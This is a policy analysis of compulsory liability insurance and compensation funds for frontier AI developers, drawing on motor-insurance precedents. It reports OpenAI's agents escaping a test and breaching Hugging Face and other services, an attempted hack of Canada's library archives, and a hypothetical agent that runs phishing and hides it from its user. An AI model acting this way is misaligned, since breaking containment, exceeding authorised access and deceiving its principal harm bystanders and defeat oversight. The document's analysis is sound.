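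The largest developers would have the least to fear from insurers refusing cover, because they can pay higher premiums, employ people to answer insurers' questions and, if the law allows it, insure themselves. A new company might have better safeguards and still fail to find cover. One answer is to treat a refusal as evidence rather than a final decision. The insurer would have to explain the refusal, and the applicant could take the explanation to an independent panel, as French drivers can.

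### What insurers will sell now

American insurers have been getting permission in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, made three exclusions for generative AI available in January. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of requests, according to CSIS. Those filing include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax. Trout and colleagues also list Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance.

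An insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply the one it asked for. CSIS expects exclusions to become common as policies come up for renewal. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting another set of exclusions for AI agents.

W.R. Berkley's especially broad wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slipped on a wet floor and the lawsuit alleged that an AI system had planned the cleaning rota, the shop might lose its cover even if the allegation was false. A licensing authority that accepted a certificate of general liability insurance without checking for a clause like this could license a developer with no useful cover.

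Many older policies do not mention AI, and Trout and colleagues report that such policies accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. A developer may think it is covered until somebody sues. Meta faced this kind of uncertainty in February, when a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

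Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's syndicates, offers up to $25 million for problems such as false statements, poor performance and breaches of regulations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but only to companies whose AI agents meet AIUC's own standard, which includes outside tests every quarter. Munich Re's policy, on sale since 2018, pays when a model performs worse than the insurer and customer agreed. CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. The AI extension to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use somebody else's, such as ChatGPT.

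Testudo, a start-up supported by Lloyd's, launched a policy in January for companies facing lawsuits over their use of generative AI. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour from basic facts about the business, the model and what the customer uses it for. This is convenient for a company adding a chatbot to its website, but it would be worrying if an insurer priced a frontier developer's catastrophe cover the same way.

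Frontier developers can buy more cover than these limits, but not much more. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects no insurer to offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $500 million limit would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, about 27 to 45 times what a single-reactor nuclear site pays for the same limit.

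Given those figures, a requirement to carry a few hundred million dollars of cover could probably take effect soon. A requirement in the billions would work as a ban unless a new source of cover were set up first.

### CSIS's four recommendations

In its September 2026 analysis, CSIS aims to increase the supply of insurance because its main worry is that ordinary businesses will avoid AI they can't insure.

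Its most urgent recommendation is an incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, with some protection from enforcement, as pilots have done since 1976. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and this requirement would probably need a new law. The database seems useful whatever one thinks about compulsory insurance, although insurers would learn much more from it about common failures than about catastrophes.

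CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to form a working group with federal agencies. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave across the country and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's required its insurers to state this for cyber risk from 2019. A lawmaker considering an insurance condition would need that map to know which policies an applicant could buy.

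For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS proposes layers of coverage like those for nuclear power, with the federal government paying only after insurers and the AI industry. Congress would prepare this backstop now but phase it in as loss data arrived. The law would have to define in advance which disasters qualify, to avoid disputes like the one between Merck and its insurers. The insurers argued that a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and the dispute, over roughly $1.4 billion, was not settled until January 2024.

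Even if this backstop never paid out, companies may take more risk because they expect the government to absorb the worst losses. The analysis overlooks this effect when it claims that the backstop would cost nothing in that case. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism programme has had this effect. Partly because of that evidence, CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first.

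The last recommendation is to license independent verification organisations and speed up work on the standards they would apply. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the research. Weil objects that developers would hire lenient verifiers. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. But a verifier could still be lenient for fear of losing its best client. CSIS argues more convincingly that an insurer could use a verifier's report while keeping its own money at stake.

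CSIS takes seriously the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's call for compulsory insurance modelled on the rules for nuclear power, but doubts that those rules would fit AI. America has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while one faulty AI model can cause losses across thousands of businesses. This is a stronger objection to requiring insurance from every business that uses AI than to requiring it from the few companies that train frontier models.

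### Can a developer insure itself?

Many large companies own a captive insurer, a subsidiary that mainly insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered the idea. If the law accepted a captive's policy, any developer with enough money would have little trouble getting cover.

Trout would not allow developers to meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. He sees the requirement as a way to involve somebody who does not share the developer's optimism or its fear of falling behind rivals. A captive's managers answer to the developer, so they have little reason to demand an expensive precaution or pay for safety research that would also help competitors. Captives also depend less than other insurers on a good financial rating, because they don't need to attract outside customers. If the largest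 companies insured themselves, smaller ones would struggle to find anyone willing to cover only them.

A captive does not add money either. Suppose the developer from the earlier example puts $5 billion of its $20 billion in assets into a captive. The captive could write a policy for $200 billion, but the two companies together would still have only $20 billion. The arrangement might help victims a little by keeping the $5 billion out of reach of the developer's other creditors.

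Trout's argument is mainly about incentives, because he thinks companies as rich as Google or Microsoft could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. Refusing to recognise such companies' captives would do very little to protect victims. Many American states let owners of large vehicle fleets insure themselves for a similar reason. A middle course would be to count only the part of a captive's cover that it had passed on to independent reinsurers, which would give those reinsurers a reason to examine the developer.

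### A mutual that developers own

Trout's preferred substitute is a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, which he also recommends as a way to stop insurers undercutting each other. Members would pay premiums based on their risk and how much they deployed. Trout argues that a mutual would be more independent than a captive because no single member would control its board. It could also borrow engineers from its members, which would help with the shortage of insurers who understand frontier models.

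In Lawfare in September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed that the mutual enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. All three work for AIUC.

A mutual would start with little money compared with the losses it might face. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, it would need ten years without a claim to save $10 billion. It would therefore need the right to demand more from its members after a disaster. Shipowners' mutuals, which insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, can do this, but they can spread a loss over thousands of ships. With five developers, a $10 billion claim would cost each $2 billion, or $2.5 billion if the one at fault was bankrupt. Reinsurance could cover part of that.

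The other difficulty is that established developers would decide the terms on which a new rival could get a licence. American antitrust law largely exempts insurance that the states regulate, but Trout notes that the exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily keep a company out. It might still quote a newcomer a very high premium or demand safeguards that only a large company could afford, so an outside body would need to review its prices.

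If developers would not form a mutual, Trout would have the government make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association. He expects this to cost developers more, and hopes the threat of it will persuade them to cooperate. American nuclear power uses both arrangements. New Jersey's experience suggests that premiums in a forced pool may instead be too low. A government that wanted to keep AI companies happy could likewise press an AI pool to keep its premiums down.

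Trout designed the insurance requirement to push developers towards one of these bodies. It would apply only to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude biological or chemical weapons attacks, or critical infrastructure failures. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, and captive insurers would not qualify. He contrasts this with a rule requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover. Insurers would compete to sell those policies but would exclude the catastrophes if the law let them.

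A $2 billion requirement is about four times what Trout thinks the market would supply, so his plan depends on a new insurer appearing. He recognises that halting AI development because nobody could buy cover would be a poor outcome. It would be safest to set up the mutual or pool first and then make its cover compulsory.

### Buying cover from the government

For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout proposed the government fee on training runs described earlier. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would estimate their probability in a yearly survey. If the experts put the chance that a run of a certain size would cause a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 million, and the fee could be set to match. A developer could not start a new frontier run unless it had taken part in the latest survey.

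The developers know the most about their models but have an obvious reason to play down the danger. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns

score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30 percent of experts say that the risk is above one in 10,000, but the group predicted that only 15 percent would. That answer earns log 2, or about 0.69. The opposite answer, which 70 percent gave and 85 percent were predicted to give, earns about −0.19. The method pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group expected. In theory, someone's honest opinion has the best chance of this, because people who hold an opinion tend to take it as a sign that others hold it too.

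Trout would also ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. That removes the reward for understating the risk, but a developer could still be tempted to exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would rely on independent experts outnumbering the developers, and on heavy fines for collusion. Even if everyone answered honestly, the experts might all be wrong, and the scoring method could not detect that.

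The fees would help pay for safety research that developers chose. The government would top up each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This favours research that many developers find useful, although one company could exploit it by disguising its own money as several small contributions.

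The programme would guarantee cover to anyone who paid the fee. But it would probably reward careful companies less than Trout hopes. He criticises the old federal indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output, so operators could not lower them by being safer. His own fee would depend on computing power and on the experts' view of models of that size. Unless the survey also asked about each company's safeguards, a careful developer and a reckless one planning equally large training runs would pay about the same.

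## Paying victims when there is no cover

Compulsory insurance laws have never led every driver to buy insurance. Every American state except New Hampshire requires liability insurance, but 15.4 percent of drivers had none in 2023 and another 18.0 percent had too little, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025). The combined share, 33.4 percent, was up ten percentage points since 2017.

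The council works out these rates by comparing, roughly, the claims that injured people make on their own uninsured-motorist cover with those they make against other drivers' insurers. The rates therefore describe drivers who injure people, rather than everyone on the road. Whether a driver counts as underinsured also depends on the victim's injuries. A $30,000 policy is plenty for a sprained wrist but far too little for a broken spine. The underinsured share can therefore rise without anyone cutting their cover, and more expensive injury claims have pushed it up. The share ranges from 4.6 percent in the District of Columbia to 49.7 percent in Colorado.

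The council revises these estimates. The NAIC quotes an earlier figure of 12.6 percent uninsured for 2019, which the council now puts at 11.6 percent.

Britain seems to have far fewer uninsured drivers. TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026) cites the Motor Insurers' Bureau's estimate that about 300,000 uninsured cars are on the road there each day. That is less than 1 percent of the number of policies in the insurers' shared database, about 42 million. The two countries' figures measure different things, but that probably can't explain a difference this large. British police seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025.

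### What the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays

The bureau is a non-profit company, and its duties to victims come from two agreements with the British government. Under the agreement on uninsured drivers, it pays court judgments for any harm that a driver had to insure against but didn't. The victim must prove the same things as against an insured driver, so the pedestrian who ran out from behind a van would get nothing from the bureau either.

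The agreement on untraced drivers covers hit-and-run crashes. The victim has nobody to sue, so the bureau investigates the crash and decides what to award.

The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* records 8,206 new claims about uninsured drivers that year and 14,712 about hit-and-run drivers. The bureau settled the claims of more than 34,000 people and paid them over £400 million, or about £12,000 each. By the end of the year, a claim took an average of 271 days to settle.

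The bureau generally does not pay passengers who got into a car knowing that it was stolen or uninsured, or insurers seeking to recover what they have paid a victim, as in the Bristol case. If an untraced driver damages property, the bureau pays for the damage only when the crash also caused a significant injury. Without this rule, people could blame an untraced driver for damage they caused themselves.

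Injury claims can be dishonest too. The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *£4 million dishonest claim dismissed following MIB investigation* describes a claim by a person hit by an untraced driver. The claim grew to about £4 million, including the cost of long-term care, but surveillance showed that the claimant's daily life did not match the disabilities described.

All this will cost motor insurers £533.1 million in 2026, according to the Motor Insurers' Bureau's *MIB Business Plan 2026*. Claims account for £438.3 million of that, after subtracting what the bureau recovers from others. Another £31.6 million goes into a fund for victims who receive regular payments instead of a lump sum. The rest pays for running the bureau, reinsurance against terrorist attacks and efforts to reduce uninsured driving.

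The levy comes to less than £13 for each of the 42 million policies. Insurers pass it on to their customers, so insured motorists pay for the harm that uninsured ones do. Uninsured drivers repay little. In 2024 the bureau recovered £17.8 million from them and from its foreign counterparts, less than 5 percent of what it paid out.

### Cover that victims buy for themselves

American drivers can buy cover against uninsured drivers, and some states require it. Uninsured-motorist cover pays for injuries, and sometimes property damage, caused by a driver who has no liability insurance or who flees the scene. Underinsured-motorist cover pays when the losses exceed the other driver's liability limit, as the Insurance Research Council's *More Drivers Are Underinsured on the Nation's Roads* explains.

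The Californian pedestrian has $200,000 of damages, and the driver who hit her has a $30,000 policy. Suppose her own car insurance includes $100,000 of underinsured-motorist cover, which also protects her on foot. California subtracts what the driver's insurer paid, so she gets another $70,000 and is still $100,000 short. In some other states she would get the full $100,000 on top of the driver's $30,000. If nobody in her household owns a car, she probably has no such cover.

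When an uninsured driver causes a crash, the law determines who bears the loss. In Britain, it falls on everyone who buys motor insurance. In America, it falls on the victim's own insurer if she bought the right cover, and otherwise on her or whoever pays her medical bills. Bystanders in Britain are therefore fairly well protected financially, even though the country has hundreds of thousands of uninsured drivers.

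### Five ways an AI victim could go unpaid

A country that made frontier developers insure would still have some victims whom no insurer paid. The table sorts the reasons into five gaps.

| Gap | Similar case on the road | Could a guarantee fund fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has no policy | Uninsured driver | Yes, and it could then pursue the developer |
| Nobody can identify the system or its operator | Hit-and-run | Partly, if the victim can show that an AI system did it |
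| The loss exceeds the limit | American driver with minimum cover | Only if the excess is modest |
| The policy excludes the harm | Carrying paying customers on a "social" policy | Yes, but banning the exclusion would be better |
| The law gives the victim no claim | Pedestrian who caused her own accident | Not unless the fund had its own rules on liability |

Going without a policy should be rare among the largest developers, because the authority would refuse them a licence. Uninsured developers are more likely to be companies just below the licensing threshold, foreign companies, or companies whose insurer has failed. The penalty for going without cover has to be larger than the premium. Britain's fixed penalty for driving uninsured is £300, which is less than the average premium, and the bureau wants it raised to £1,200, about twice that premium. A frontier developer might save $30 million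 or more a year by not insuring, so a $1 million fine would do little to deter it.

A fund for AI should recover more of what it pays out than the bureau does. Most uninsured drivers could never repay a serious injury claim, but a developer with billions of dollars could repay $20 million. The fund would in effect advance victims the money until the developer paid.

The bureau is already preparing for a similar problem with self-driving cars. It wants victims of uninsured ones to be able to claim compensation, and it wants the right to recover the money from the manufacturer when the vehicle was at fault. It doesn't think motorists who pay premiums should bear the cost of faulty technology.

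Victims cannot always identify who harmed them. The bureau receives nearly two hit-and-run claims for every claim about an uninsured driver, even though cars have number plates, which AI agents lack. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June 2026. The research lab Transluce found the attempts and reported them to the Canadian government in late September. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The attempts apparently failed. Had they succeeded, the library would have had a good idea of who was responsible, but perhaps not enough evidence to win in court.

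A fund could pay for losses above a policy's limit, such as the remaining $10 million when a $50 million policy covers a $60 million harm. For much larger losses, it would need the kind of industry-wide or government money discussed earlier.

If a fund paid for whatever the policies left out, an insurer could lower its price by excluding more, and every developer would share the cost through the levy. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau largely avoids this by requiring the car's insurer to pay even when the policy excludes the claim. An AI fund could adopt the same rule, or lawmakers could forbid such exclusions.

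Some victims may have no claim in law. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Because the user was careful, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one.

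The British bureau pays only when a driver is liable, and a fund built on the same principle could not pay these victims. Weil's remedy is SB 358, a Rhode Island bill he helped design. The developer would have to pay if the agent did something that would make a human liable, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. For wrongs that depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, a court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer from the same conduct in a person. The developer could try to rebut this presumption.

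A fund could instead adopt Weil's test for its own payments without changing the liability rules. But it would then be a public compensation scheme, and developers would be paying for harm that no court had held them responsible for.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is the best-documented case so far of a frontier developer's system harming a bystander. It also shows that a victim can go unpaid for a reason that has little to do with insurance.

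The damage seems to have been limited. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* says Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a few internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company still had to investigate more than 17,000 actions. It used a Chinese open-weight model for this because commercial AI tools could not tell the victim from the attacker and refused to analyse the attacker's code. Hugging Face has not published what the investigation cost.

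OpenAI's costs are a little clearer. The company spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may simply have diverted the computing power from research. The company found that its agents had breached four other services.

Hugging Face was at first like a hit-and-run victim. It disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. If OpenAI had not investigated, or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know whom to seek compensation from.

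Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Most of the computing power would have gone towards protecting other people against future attacks, so the request for it was not really a claim for damages. A court would probably have awarded Hugging Face only its own losses, which may have been a small fraction of the $100 million.

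Delangue did not want to sue. *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that a start-up of about 200 people did not necessarily have "the legal resources or the will". He also called OpenAI a good partner and said AI needed more collaboration.

In September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party, so the suit would not compensate Hugging Face. The group relies partly on AB 316, a California law that prevents companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

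California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling its behaviour a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and pay penalties (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI replied that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Penalties would punish OpenAI but would not compensate Hugging Face, the company it harmed.

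Press coverage of the dispute mentions no payment to Hugging Face, either by OpenAI or by any insurer.

None of the five gaps clearly explains this. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, reportedly had up to $300 million of cover and could have paid from its own funds. Its policy may exclude tests of unreleased models, but nobody outside the company seems to know. Hugging Face might also have a reasonable legal claim. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that negligence fits the incident better than the federal hacking law, because OpenAI chose to run the models without safeguards in an environment that failed to contain them.

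The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face decided a lawsuit wasn't worth it. A small company that has lost a few hundred thousand dollars and depends on good relations with the largest developers will often make the same choice. Insurers don't pay claims that nobody makes, however much cover the law requires. Most road victims don't face this problem, because they can claim from a stranger's insurer without going to court and will never need anything else from the driver.

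Hugging Face could have turned to its own cyber insurance, if it had any. But Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) raises the question of whether insurers will treat an intrusion by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event. According to The Record, Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If a policy covered only malicious attacks, an insurer might cite that statement to deny a claim.

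A fund with a cheap claims process could have helped. Suppose Hugging Face had spent $2 million (an invented figure) on the investigation. It could have filed a claim with the fund, which would have checked OpenAI's records, paid the $2 million and billed OpenAI's insurer. The two companies could have stayed on good terms because the fund would have handled any dispute.

### Who would pay into an AI fund

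When the European Parliament suggested a compensation fund for robots in 2017, it left most of the details open, including where the money would come from. Britain pays for its motor compensation fund through a levy on motor insurers. A similar levy on AI insurers alone would raise very little. If five frontier developers each paid $40 million a year in premiums, a levy at the British rate of about 2.7 percent of premiums would raise just over $5 million. The levy would also add to the costs of the few insurers willing to sell this cover.

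A levy on developers' revenue from AI would raise more. For example, a 0.1 percent levy on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million a year. Revenue is easy to measure and roughly follows how much people use a developer's models, which should be related to how many strangers those models harm. But a careful developer would pay the same rate as a careless one. The fund could reduce this unfairness by recovering what it can from whoever caused each loss, so that the levy mostly pays for cases in which nobody can identify the system. It could also offer a discount to developers that keep detailed logs, since these make such cases rarer.

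Open-weight developers are harder to charge because they may earn nothing from a model, even though anyone can run a copy. Lawmakers could require a single payment at release, based on tests of what the model can do, and exempt weak models. Or they could charge the businesses that host open models or rent out the computers that run them. Hugging Face, whose main business is hosting open models, would then pay part of the charge, while people who run models on their own machines would pay nothing.

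Foreign developers raise the same difficulty. The model that Hugging Face used in its investigation came from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and an American fund would struggle to make it pay. Motor insurers solved a similar problem long ago with the Green Card system, which covers 47 countries. If a French lorry hits someone in Leeds, the British bureau makes sure that the victim can claim in Britain, and the French bureau guarantees the money. The British bureau gives the same guarantee for British drivers abroad.

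An AI version would need a fund in each country and enough trust between countries for the funds to pay the bills they send each other. European countries might manage that, but the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to it soon. Until then, a country could charge the local businesses that sell access to foreign models.

The fund could pay people harmed by a model whose developer contributed nothing, just as the British bureau compensates victims of uninsured drivers, who pay no levy. A bystander has no say in which model harms her, so it would be odd for her compensation to depend on who developed the model. Developers that do pay would reasonably object that they were subsidising competitors. If most of the fund's money went to victims of free or foreign models, a contribution from general taxes would be fairer.

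### What a victim would have to prove

Someone claiming from the fund should have to show how much she lost, that an AI system probably caused the loss, and that a person who had done the same thing would have been liable. She shouldn't have to identify the model. If she knows who the developer's insurer is, she should try claiming from that insurer first.

Proving that an AI system caused the loss is the difficult part. After a car crash, nobody doubts that a car was involved. After a break-in to a company's computers, the traces of an AI agent may look much like those of a human criminal, or of a criminal using an AI tool. If the fund paid whenever a victim suspected an AI, it would soon be insuring the whole economy against hacking. If it demanded the sort of evidence that Hugging Face assembled, it would pay only victims with expert staff. (Cases of deliberate misuse would need the choices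 about liability described earlier.)

The fund could investigate claims itself, as the British bureau does when a driver can't be traced. It would need the power to make developers search their records. If a dentist's patient files disappeared one night, for example, the fund could ask each developer whether any of its agents had contacted the dentist's server that night. OpenAI said in August that it had searched more than 7 billion logs after the Hugging Face incident, so such searches are possible, though expensive.

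The fund could also keep the answers confidential. Publishing complete records, as Delangue asked OpenAI to do, would show competitors how OpenAI's models behave without safeguards. A developer would have less reason to object if only a few investigators saw the records.

Some victims will never suspect that an AI harmed them, so they won't claim. At an event in August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting (LawAI, 2026). Mandatory reporting is mainly a safety measure, but it would also help victims claim if developers had to tell the people affected.

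None of this would identify a model that somebody ran privately, so the fund would have to rely on the victim's own evidence, and fraud would be easy. A failing business could download an open-weight model, tell it to wipe the company's servers, and then claim for the damage. Britain's rule on property damage by untraced drivers addresses the same risk. An AI fund could likewise pay less when nobody has identified the system, perhaps by covering injuries and repairs but not lost profits.

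### When one loss empties the fund

Britain's bureau keeps very little money compared with what it owes. At the end of 2024 it expected to pay about £3 billion on claims it was already liable for, but had £236 million in investments and a £100 million credit line. Each year it collects from insurers roughly the cash it expects to need that year, plus a small buffer. If an insurer goes bankrupt, the others cover its share.

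This is reasonable for motor insurance. The bureau can predict next year's claims fairly well, and tens of millions of motorists will still be driving and buying policies, even after a terrible crash.

An AI fund might collect $100 million a year, pay $75 million for small claims and save $25 million. After ten years of paying every valid claim in full, it would have $250 million. If an agent run by someone nobody can identify then did $10 billion of damage, the fund could pay only 2.5 cents for each dollar lost, and it would have nothing left for the small claims that arrived the next week.

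It could not have saved enough in time. If the fund saves s dollars a year and the yearly chance of a loss of L dollars is p, the chance that the loss comes before the fund has saved enough to pay it is

1 − (1 − p)^(L/s)

If p is 1 percent, a fund that saves $25 million a year needs 400 years to accumulate $10 billion and has a 98 percent chance of being too late. To bring that chance below 10 percent, it would have to save $1 billion a year for ten years, which would make the levy nearly eleven times as high.

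Collecting the money afterwards would also be difficult. If the fund borrowed $10 billion at 5 percent, the interest alone would be $500 million a year, five times the levy. The developers that had to pay would be facing frightened customers and investors, and perhaps new restrictions, because of the same disaster. Any insurers that contributed might also have large claims to pay.

The Michigan Catastrophic Claims Association (MCCA), a fund that reimburses motor insurers for the most expensive medical care, has survived for decades. *MCCA's annual report showcases continued commitment to transparency and fiscal responsibility* (2026) puts the number of catastrophic claims at 49,895. Since July 2026 the MCCA has charged $84 a year for each vehicle with unlimited medical cover. Drivers who choose less cover pay $19, which goes towards an old deficit.

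Each of those claims was a catastrophe for one family but a small part of the fund's costs. When the association did fall short, it could spread the deficit over millions of vehicles at a few dollars each. A fund with only five AI developers to charge could not spread a deficit so widely. A start-up founded after an AI disaster would also resent paying for it, and might set up in another country instead.

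A lawmaker could protect small claims by keeping the fund's money in two accounts and limiting what it pays for any one event. In the example, a $200 million limit would give victims of the $10 billion disaster 2% of their losses, and they would depend on the government for nearly all the rest. But the fund would still fully compensate a shopkeeper who lost $50,000 to a different agent that year.

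## Judging whether compulsory insurance reduces harm

Compulsory insurance could make roads safer, because premiums that rise with risk give people a reason to drive carefully or drive less. It could also make roads more dangerous, because insured drivers no longer pay for the damage they cause. Researchers can study which effect is stronger by comparing road deaths in American states that had passed an insurance law with deaths in states that had not. States adopted these laws at different times, with 22 requiring insurance by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

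### Road deaths after the law changed

Cohen and Dehejia made this comparison for the years 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003; published in a journal in 2004). They controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as unemployment and crime. They also excluded states in the years they had no-fault laws, because most states that adopted no-fault limits on drivers' lawsuits began requiring insurance at the same time.

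The insurance laws reduced uninsured driving by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13 percent. Where states also checked for insurance at vehicle registration, the rate fell by another 1.7 points.

The effect on deaths is much less clear. In the most direct comparison, the laws made no measurable difference. The estimated effect is about one fewer death per million people a year, from an average of roughly 200, with a margin of error from a 5 percent fall to a 4 percent rise.

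Cohen and Dehejia then estimated how traffic deaths changed when people bought insurance because of the law. They used the law as an "instrumental variable", which amounts to dividing its effect on deaths by its effect on uninsured driving. Directly comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could have misled them, since a poor state might have more uninsured drivers and also older cars. They calculated that each one-percentage-point drop in uninsured drivers led to about 2 percent more deaths, which they attribute to moral hazard.

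There are good reasons to doubt the 2 percent figure. It implies that the laws raised deaths by about 5 percent, yet the direct comparison found no effect. The two calculations probably disagree because data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976, so the 2 percent estimate uses 489 state-years of data, while the direct comparison uses 803. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the years close to each law's passage, the estimate shrank to about a fifth of its size and could easily have been due to chance.

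The effect also seems too large. If insuring 1 percent of drivers raises total deaths by 2 percent, and those drivers were average before, they must have become three times as dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that they were already riskier than average. Drivers who started at three times the average risk would need to become only two-thirds more dangerous, but that is still a large increase for people who could die in their own crashes.

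Enforcement may matter more than the law itself. In another comparison, a law without checks was associated with about 9 more deaths per million people, while a law with checks both at registration and after accidents was associated with about 18 fewer. This may be because people who stay uninsured drive cautiously to avoid the police, as Cohen and Dehejia suggest, or because states that enforce insurance laws strictly also enforce speed limits strictly.

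The study also estimates that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6 percent, though earlier studies had mixed results. A no-fault motor law reduces what a careless driver owes to others, whereas a no-fault rule for AI developers would make them pay even if they had been careful. The motor result is therefore more a warning about laws that shield developers from liability, such as Illinois SB 3444, than about strict liability.

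On balance, later studies slightly support moral hazard. *On the Road Again*, which covers 48 states from 1982 to 2006, found that a 10 percent higher minimum insurance requirement was associated with about 1 percent more deaths. But only ten states raised their minimums, and the main estimate was only weakly significant under the usual test. Compulsory insurance itself had a significant effect in just one of the study's four models. Britain requires unlimited cover for injuries and has far fewer road deaths per person than the United States, so if generous cover does increase deaths, other factors clearly matter more.

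*Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) examines a different change, in which fourteen states and the District of Columbia let unauthorised immigrants get driving licences. Liability cover rose by 1 percent and insurance claims also rose, but deaths did not measurably change. A licence may lead people to drive more and to report more of their accidents, so these results are weak evidence about whether insurance made anyone careless.

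The evidence that compulsory insurance increases deaths is weak, and there is no good evidence that it reduces them. Its benefit to injured people is much better established.

### Whether a higher premium makes people careful

The state studies measure the effect of being insured at all. Other studies test whether people drive differently when an accident costs them more, which is closer to the effect that supporters of an AI insurance requirement hope for.

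*On the Road Again* reviews several studies of whether drivers respond to the financial consequences of accidents. In Israel, a study of insurance arranged by employers found that cutting a driver's accident costs by $100 raised the annual chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a tenth. In Quebec, collisions and traffic violations fell after insurers began to base premiums on drivers' records, a practice called experience rating. Dutch data also show drivers responding to experience rating. A French study from 2003 found no significant effect, but a later one found that drivers with less than 15 years' experience did respond.

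Monitoring seems to help too. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer. Because they volunteered, an insurer that monitored everyone might see a smaller improvement.

Experience rating would probably influence an AI developer in the same way for ordinary claims, such as wrong refunds or leaked data. It can't do much about a disaster that may never have happened. Monitoring is the better model for such disasters, provided the insurer knows which behaviour is dangerous. Motor insurers have learned from millions of crashes that hard braking is a sign of dangerous driving, but AI insurers do not yet have comparable evidence about catastrophes.

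Even a motor premium that equals a driver's expected claims leaves out some of the harm his driving causes. Suppose a million drivers each pay $500 a year for collisions with other cars, and each driver's risk is proportional to the number of cars on the road. One more driver raises everyone's risk by a millionth, which costs each of the others a twentieth of a cent, or $500 in total. The new driver pays $500 for his own claims but doesn't pay the $500 he adds to everyone else's.

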